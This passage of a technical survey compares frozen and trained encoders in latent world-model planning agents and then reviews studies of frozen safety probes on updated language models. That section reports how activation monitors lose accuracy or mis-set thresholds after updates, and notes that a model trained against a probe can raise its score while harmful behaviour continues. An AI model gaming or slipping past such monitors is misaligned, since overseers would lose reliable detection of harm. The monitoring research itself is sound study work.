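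The quantity of data explains part of the pattern. LeWorldModel was 67 points behind DINO-WM on Wall, where the recordings contain about 86,000 transitions, and only 6 points behind on Push-T, where they contain 2.2 million. According to *LeWorldModel*, recordings with little variety weaken SIGReg. But the Meta-World recordings contain more than a million transitions, and LeWorldModel was still 35 points behind on the simpler reaching task.

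Three other agents in the study also learned their encoders from these recordings. DreamerV3 averaged 30.2%, TD-MPC2 17.7% and IRIS 26.0%. None received rewards, which TD-MPC2 in particular relies on. Still, every agent that trained its encoder from scratch averaged less than half as much as the weakest agent with a frozen encoder. When recordings are limited, using a pretrained encoder looks much safer.

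That doesn't show that freezing is better than continuing to train a pretrained encoder, because the study includes no agent that does this. Song and colleagues call joint training an important next step, because frozen features can't adapt to prediction. *LeWorldModel* identifies pretraining on large video collections as an important next step. Testing an agent that combined pretraining with joint training would come close to the fair test described above.

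### Which frozen encoder plans best

Terver and colleagues held the rest of the agent fixed and compared four frozen encoders of the same size: DINOv2, DINOv3, V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. They equalised the number of patches, so the encoders differed mainly in their weights.

The two DINO encoders clearly did better than the two V-JEPA encoders. Terver and colleagues attribute this to DINO separating objects more sharply. When a block moves, only the vectors for a few patches change, and the predictor can learn that easily. If information about the block is spread over many patches, the predictor has to distinguish the block's movement from everything else.

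DINOv3 did clearly better than DINOv2 only on realistic images. In the simple mazes, predictors trained on DINOv3 took longer to learn and ended with lower success rates. The table shows the encoders that the May 2026 version of the paper recommends, with its final results.

| Test | Recommended encoder | Terver and colleagues' agent | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | DINOv2, small | 83.9% | 81.6% | – |
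| Wall | DINOv2, small | 78.8% | 64.1% | – |
| RoboCasa, reach | DINOv3, large | 25.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| RoboCasa, place | DINOv3, large | 30.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |
| Real robot videos (action score) | DINOv3, large | 48.2 | 39.4 | 42.9 |

RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen that none of the agents had trained in. The action score measures how closely the planned actions match those in a recording, so no robot moved in that test. Better predictors and training also contributed to these figures, so the encoder accounts for only part of the improvement.

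Larger encoders helped on the real recordings but not in simulation. Terver and colleagues suggest that simple tasks may gain nothing from the extra capacity, that a larger latent space may be harder to search, and that larger models may need more training than they received. If the second suggestion is right, an encoder can hurt planning by including too much information, which matters for the choice between freezing and training.

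In an encoder comparison published in October 2026, Song and colleagues found even larger differences. They trained separate predictors for DINOv2, DINOv3, and SigLIP2, an encoder trained on images paired with text. They also combined DINOv2 and DINOv3, training one predictor to take both sets of features as input and predict both.

| Test | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large | SigLIP2 | Both DINO encoders |
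|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 81.2% | 52.1% | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| PointMaze | 45.8% | 56.2% | 37.5% | 59.4% |
| Meta-World, reach | 8.3% | 75.0% | 33.3% | 77.1% |
| RoboCasa, reach | 40.6% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Real robot videos (action score) | 40.2 | 30.3 | 35.5 | 41.5 |
| Average of all ten tests | 47.7 | 53.7 | 37.3 | 63.0 |

Success on the Meta-World reaching task ranged from 8.3% to 75.0% depending on the frozen encoder. Song and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested Terver and colleagues' agent, which succeeded 20.8% of the time with the small DINOv2 and 66.7% with the large DINOv3. So the small DINOv2 seems to lack something this task needs, or to represent it too weakly for the distance to reflect it.

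Terver and colleagues' own tests suggest what this might be. With the small DINOv2 and the robot's body position as an extra input, their agent succeeded on the reaching task 58.2% of the time. Without body position, they saw the arm get close to its goal and then oscillate, because the latents hardly changed over the last small distance. Body position gives that distance exactly. An engineer can therefore sometimes make up for a gap in a frozen encoder by adding a sensor, without retraining the image encoder.

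Combining two frozen encoders is another remedy. The pair averaged 63.0 over the ten tests, slightly more than the 61.3 Song and colleagues got by picking the better DINO encoder for each test after seeing the results. With two encoders, the predictor has more features to process, so planning presumably takes more compute.

These comparisons show that features matter a great deal, but not that training the encoder would supply the missing ones. On the Meta-World reaching task, LeWorldModel, whose encoder was trained on recordings of that environment, succeeded 16.7% of the time, no better than Terver and colleagues' agent with the worse frozen encoder. LeWorldModel's loss doesn't guarantee that the last few centimetres of an arm's movement will clearly change the distance between embeddings.

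### When the encoder isn't the limit

An agent that fails with a frozen encoder may have all the information it needs. Song and colleagues' results contain a useful example, because LaLa-World and Terver and colleagues' agent can use the same small DINOv2. With that encoder, LaLa-World raised success on Push-T from 68.8% to 81.2% and on Wall from 79.2% to 95.8%. The features that made this possible were available to the earlier agent too, so its lower rates weren't a ceiling set by the encoder. (On PointMaze, success fell from 60.4% to 45.8%, so the new predictor isn't better everywhere.)

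The planner can matter as much as the encoder. Song and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy method with a general-purpose language model, which received the current and goal images, proposed plans in words, and revised them based on each plan's cost. With Claude Opus 5 in this role, success on the RoboCasa reaching task rose from 40.6% to 53.1%, using 80 imagined plans where the cross-entropy method had used 54,000. On PointMaze, success fell from 56.2% to 31.2%. Because the language model receives the images directly, it may use information that the frozen encoder leaves out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the encoder, but it shows that an agent can get outside help with perception while its own encoder stays frozen.

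### How far ahead the agent can plan

If neither the predictor nor the planner causes the failure, the score itself may. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how far away a goal can be before latent distance stops being a useful guide. The study used Meta-World and five frozen encoders of similar size: V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2.1, VideoMAEv2, VideoPrism and DINOv2. The predictor's architecture was the same for all five.

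Their test starts from a moment in a successful expert demonstration. The world model imagines the expert's next actions and 100 random alternatives, each for $K$ steps. The target is the image that the expert reached $L$ steps after the starting moment. With $\hat z_{t+k}(a)$ for the latent predicted after $k$ steps of the action sequence $a$, and $z_{t+L}$ for the target's latent, the score is

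$$J_L(a)=\min_{1\le k\le K}\big[1-\cos(\hat z_{t+k}(a),\,z_{t+L})\big]$$

A sequence scores well if any state along its imagined path comes close to the target. The *plannable range* is the largest $L$ at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random sequences score better than the expert's.

When the model imagined five steps ahead, the range was between five and ten steps, depending on the encoder. The tasks take an expert between 16 and 53 steps, typically about 33. On recordings from a real robot, the range was shorter, between zero and five steps, although the robot and step length were different.

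Alrasheed and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

- A predictor 81 times larger made more accurate predictions but didn't extend the range.
- Training the predictor on five-step forecasts instead of one-step forecasts extended the range from five to ten steps with V-JEPA 2.1. Training on forecasts of up to 20 steps added nothing more.
- Changing the encoder moved the range between five and ten steps.
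- Letting the model imagine all the way to the target extended the range to at least 20 steps, the furthest they tested.

When the agent imagines only short plans, the encoder matters somewhat, but the length of the plan matters more. The most telling experiment replaced the learned encoder and predictor with the real simulator, which forecast each plan perfectly, and scored the results by the true distances of the hand and the objects from the target. The planner still imagined only five steps. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps ahead, but only 41% when the target was 20 steps ahead, where the learned world model succeeded 40% of the time.

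Better features could hardly have helped at 20 steps, since exact knowledge of the scene didn't. As in DotWall, a good plan may have to start by moving away from the goal, for example when the gripper has to go around to the other side of an object. Retraining the encoder would help only if it made distance reflect something else, such as the time needed to reach the goal. Yu and Ye did something similar by training a small cost network on a frozen world model.

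The researchers also let the agent control the simulated arm, using V-JEPA 2.1 on 16 tasks.

| Target | Steps imagined | New image after each step? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final goal | 5 | No | 23% |
| Final goal | 5 | Yes | 30% |
| Final goal | 30 | No | 36% |
| Final goal | 30 | Yes | 52% |
| Subgoals five steps ahead | 5 | Yes | 76% |

Imagining 30 steps takes six times as much computation. When the researchers cut the number of candidate plans to compensate, success was still 47%. The subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert's demonstration of the same episode, which a robot with a new task wouldn't have.

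With targets equally close, the learned world model reached 76% and the simulator, which has perfect knowledge of the scene, reached 92%. The gap of about 16 points gives a rough idea of how much a better encoder could add. The encoder, the predictor and the use of latent distance all contribute to the gap, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

DINOv2 did best when the target was the final goal or a subgoal 20 steps ahead, but V-JEPA 2.1 did best with subgoals five steps ahead. Terver and colleagues preferred DINO, but they tested only the older V-JEPA encoders, so their finding conflicts with this one less than it seems to.

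Alrasheed and colleagues did not test jointly trained encoders, so the exact range may differ for an agent like LeWorldModel. They recommend varying the length of the imagined plan before attributing a short range to the encoder. Plan length is mostly not a concern in the comparison between LeWorldModel and DINO-WM. The goals were 25 commands away and both agents imagined 25 commands ahead, so the goal lay at the end of the imagined plan, where distance works best. Song and colleagues' Meta-World tests are harder to interpret. The agents imagined six steps ahead in 20-step episodes, so some of their failures may have had nothing to do with the encoder.

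## How much does the goal move when the encoder is trained?

An agent with a frozen encoder loses whatever further training would have added. But further training has its own drawback if it changes which outcomes the agent prefers. The lamp example used invented numbers to show how this could happen without anyone changing the objective module. Researchers can measure how much the preferences of real networks change.

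### Scoring the same scenes twice

To measure how much the goal moves, a tester can score a fixed set of observations with the objective module, train the encoder further, then score the same observations again with the same module and compare the two rankings. If the goal is a photograph, the tester has to decide beforehand whether to re-encode it, since that choice is part of the objective.

The usual way to compare rankings is Spearman's correlation. If observation $i$ moves by $d_i$ places among $n$ observations, then

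$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five scenes rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 before the update and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 after it. Four scenes have moved by one place each, so the squared rank differences sum to 4 and $\rho = 1-24/120 = 0.8$. The correlation is high, but the scene that ranked first is now second. A planner acts on the top-ranked outcome, so if these scenes were its five possible outcomes, it would now choose a different one. If the ranks had become 1, 5, 4, 3, 2 instead, the correlation would be zero, but the planner would make the same choice as before.

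A tester should therefore also report whether the top choice changed, and how bad the new choice is by the old standard. With $o_{\text{old}}$ and $o_{\text{new}}$ for the scenes that the old and new encoders rank first, the second quantity is

$$J_0(o_{\text{new}})-J_0(o_{\text{old}})$$

If the two best scenes were nearly tied, this is close to zero and the swap hardly matters. In the lamp example it is $1-0.04=0.96$, because the agent now picks an outcome that scored much worse under the old encoder. For a planner that uses the cross-entropy method, the overlap between the old and new sets of best plans also matters, because the planner refits its distribution to the whole set.

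The choice of scenes also matters, because ordinary recordings rarely contain the odd situations that a planner finds when it minimizes the objective. A good test set would include photographs of outcomes that the agent reached by planning with the new encoder.

Han and colleagues came close to this test when they compared reward checkpoints in MPAIL2, but they trained the reward head at the same time as the encoder.

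### Two variances from a language model

The Lipschitz bound from *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* limits a score's change to $L$ times the distance its latent has moved, but the actual change is often much smaller. For a linear head, $C(z)=w\cdot z$, a latent that moves from $b$ to $a$ changes the score by

$$C(a)-C(b)=\|w\|\,\|a-b\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the direction in which the latent moved. Here $L=\|w\|$, so the score changes by the full amount only if the latent moves straight along $w$. For a latent of 4,096 numbers, a movement in a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/64, and the score changes by about a sixty-fourth of the limit.

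The paper's experiment, published in July 2026, trains an 8-billion-parameter language model to write better responses. The reward is the output of an ordinary reward model plus 0.3 times a shaping score, which a small fixed network computes from latents of the prompt and the response. In one version the latents come from a frozen copy of the language model, and in the other from the model being trained.

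Over 1,000 training steps, the shaping score had a variance of 0.002 with the frozen encoder and 0.087 with the changing one. The paper does not state which inputs these variances cover. If the same prompts and responses had gone in at every step, the frozen encoder and fixed network would have given identical scores each time, with zero variance. So the inputs probably changed, perhaps because the model wrote different responses as it learned. The 0.087 would then reflect changes in both the encoder and the responses.

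Even without that problem, the variance can rise without any change in ranking, as it would if every score rose by the same amount between two checkpoints. The movement was also modest compared with the rest of the reward. A variance of 0.087 is a standard deviation of about 0.29, which the weight of 0.3 reduces to 0.09, while the ordinary reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 on a separate set of responses.

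The experiment measured the trained model's behaviour on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses. The win rate was 90.8% with the frozen encoder, 87.1% with the changing one, and 84.3% with no shaping. Shaping with the drifting score still helped, but it added only 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 for the frozen encoder.

This is reasonable evidence that a frozen encoder gives a steadier and more useful training signal. It doesn't show that the model learned a different goal, since a noisier reward could also have lowered the win rate. The shaping score is also an unlikely place to find a changed goal, because it is designed to leave the best policy unchanged.

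### Curiosity on random features

Researchers were already weighing stable features against learned ones in 2018, in agents that act out of curiosity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded an agent for its own failures of prediction:

$$r_t=\|P(o_t,a_t)-E(o_{t+1})\|^2$$

The agent therefore seeks out situations it can't yet predict. Burda and colleagues wanted an encoder that was compact, kept the important information and stayed stable while the agent learned. The simplest stable encoder they tried was a network with fixed random weights. They compared it with an encoder trained on inverse dynamics, which kept changing.

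Random features make the reward more stable, but not constant. Freezing the encoder stops the features from changing, but the predictor is still learning, so a situation becomes less rewarding as it becomes familiar, which is the purpose of a curiosity reward.

The agents played 48 Atari games without receiving the game score. In 70% of the games, the agent with random features scored higher than one that acted at random. The agent with inverse-dynamics features did so in 75%, and it beat the agent with random features in 55%. Burda and colleagues think random features did so well partly because the predictor had a fixed target and partly because Atari images are simple enough for a random network to keep most of the information that matters.

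Learned features had a clearer advantage on new levels of Super Mario Bros. Practice on the first level helped both agents on the second, which looks similar, but only the agent with learned features benefited when moving to a level with night-time colours. Burda and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

The encoder that kept changing did slightly better overall. This shows that an agent can cope with a changing reward when the reward is supposed to change. But Burda and colleagues didn't hold the predictor fixed to measure how the changing encoder alone altered the ranking of situations.

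Learned features also did better than random ones in later work on reward learning. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the reward learned by a deep network was consistently closer to the true reward than a linear reward on random features was. But the linear reward used at most ten features, so the result is weak evidence against freezing a large pretrained encoder.

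### Fixed probes on retrained language models

The most direct tests come from language models. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that scores a model's internal activations for some property, such as whether a request is harmful. It has the same structure as a linear reward head on an encoder. Several researchers have trained a probe on one version of a model and applied it, unchanged, to a later version.

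They mostly measure AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Neither AUC nor the ranking test depends on the scores' units, but AUC, unlike the ranking test, requires outside labels and is unaffected by changes in order among the harmful prompts or among the harmless ones.

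*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test, with 2,520 completed comparisons across two models, four kinds of probe and twelve kinds of update. Each probe scored the same held-out prompts before and after the update. Quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision, reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%, with a median change of −0.037.

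The probes differed greatly in how well they survived the same set of updates:

| What the probe detects | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% |
| Requests the model should refuse | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% |

If an agent has several objective heads on one encoder, an update could likewise leave one head almost unaffected and another badly out of date, so testing only one head would not be enough. The purpose of the training does not reliably predict which head will fail. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most damage to the privacy probes, but fine-tuning for safety left the refusal probes fairly stable.

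New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information had mostly survived in a different form. Duan also fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using the same prompts in both models and no labels. In a smaller set of tests, this map repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though the standard was lenient: a case counted as repaired if the map recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70.

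In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) fitted probes to models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 steps, all six probes had fallen to near chance. A map fitted without labels fully restored the probes in all nine cases tested. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, and recovering the rest required a map that also stretched or skewed the latents. The rotation and rescaling described earlier therefore seem to occur together in practice.

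In other models, a fixed probe still works after much larger training runs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied each probe to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on one set of prompts and by −0.015 to +0.053 on another.

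The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. If rotation were the only change and the scores formed simple bell curves, a 30-degree rotation would leave the probe with 87% of the separation available in the new model. On the models trained to reason, where the rotation was 30 to 35 degrees, the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score.

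These results may differ from Duan's partly because the two studies chose layers and tokens for their probes differently. Tsatsos chose the layer that best separated the prompts and averaged over the last eight tokens, while Duan used six preset layers and only the last token. An objective head that relies on a clear, redundant signal may well keep working after an encoder update that would break a head relying on a faint one.

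### When the ranking holds but the score moves

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a failure that a ranking test would miss. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then reused the probes and thresholds after 16 updates to public models, and repeated the test for two of the updates on a second set of prompts.

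No AUC changed by more than 0.0058 in these 18 comparisons. But the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled in ten of them, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one it fell by about 95%. That update, to a chat version of the model Mistral 7B, also cut the share of harmful prompts flagged from 74% to 37%. (The new version handles long texts differently, so the weights may not be the only cause.)

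As a check on the measurement, one unchanged model was run on two types of processor. The share of harmless prompts flagged stayed within 0.3% of its original value, so computing noise can't explain the larger changes.

Most of the changes came from shifts in the average and spread of the scores. A planner that compares plans by this score alone would still choose the same plan, provided the order stayed the same. But a robot that stops working once its cost falls below 0.1 might stop too early, and one that rejects any plan with a danger score above 5 might start accepting dangerous plans. If the score is one term in a larger cost, a wider spread gives that term more influence.

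The ranking test is therefore enough only if the agent uses the objective just to compare outcomes. If the agent uses a threshold, the tester also has to count how many scenes cross it. If the agent adds several costs together, the tester has to rank the scenes by the total.

### What would count as a changed goal

A fixed head can start ranking scenes differently because the encoder has improved, for example at locating a block in dim light. The agent then does more of what its designer wanted. Tsatsos found something like this in the chat version of one model, where an unchanged probe's AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.76 on prompts from a source it had never trained on.

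To tell an improvement from a change of goal, a tester needs a standard that depends on neither encoder, such as measured block positions or people's ratings of the scenes. Agreement with the old ranking isn't enough, because every corrected mistake would count as drift.

| | Fixed head's ranking | Agreement with the outside standard | What the agent brings about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless movement | Same | Same | The same outcomes |
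| Improved discrimination | Different | Better | The intended outcome more often |
| Changed goal | Different | Worse | Some other outcome, reliably |

The word "reliably" in the last row matters because an agent can also get worse at pursuing the same goal. A robot that used to place the block correctly and now drops it in random places has lost an ability. If it instead leaves the block alone every time and carefully straightens the lamp, its goal has changed in the sense that matters to its owner.

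Refitting the head tests whether the encoder still has the information needed to match the standard. If a refitted head agrees with the standard again, the encoder has kept that information and the old head was decoding it incorrectly. If refitting doesn't help, the encoder may have lost the information. In both cases the objective had drifted, because the old head was scoring the world differently.

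A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the encoder's weights. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested a probe on a language model before and after adapting the model's prompt, which doesn't change its weights. The probe scored between 0.77 and 0.83 on the original activations and between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted ones. Padding the input to the same length lowered the scores similarly, so much of the failure may have been unrelated to what the model learned from the new prompt. A robot's objective head might fail in the same way if someone moved the camera, so the ranking test has to use exactly the same images both times.

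Scores alone aren't enough to predict what an agent will do. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed language models through later stages of training. The accuracy of a frozen probe and the model's own answers changed differently from the accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage. When a model is trained directly against a frozen probe, as in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the probe's score can improve while the harmful behaviour continues.

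### Has a planning agent changed its goal?

No published experiment seems to have shown a planning agent pursuing a different goal because of encoder updates alone, though one may exist, since the relevant work is spread across robotics, reinforcement learning and language models. The probe studies don't show this, because they use probes only to monitor the model, not to select its actions.

*Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) provides the nearest robot evidence. It varied how quickly a pretrained image encoder learned while the part of the policy that produces actions stayed frozen. Small encoder updates made the robot better at aligning objects exactly, and larger ones made it worse. This fits the idea that a fixed module can tolerate only so much change in its input. However, the fixed module produced actions rather than scoring outcomes, and another module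 between it and the encoder kept training. The result also doesn't suggest that the robot was aiming for a different position.

Among agents that plan, Bai and Xiong's ablation on Push-T comes closest to measuring how much the goal moves when the encoder is trained. Redesigning a cost head lowered the planner's success, even though the planner never used that head. But the predictor had changed along with the encoder, so the planner may still have preferred the right outcomes but made worse forecasts.

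The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in simulation. Researchers could train an agent to put a block in place, then continue training its encoder on recordings in which people mostly move a lamp. To rule out the predictor as the cause, the simulator could carry out each candidate plan and produce the final image. Both versions of the encoder would process that image, and the same objective module would score the results. If the agent repeatedly straightened the lamp and ignored the block with the new encoder, but returned to the block when the old one was restored, the encoder would be the only remaining explanation.
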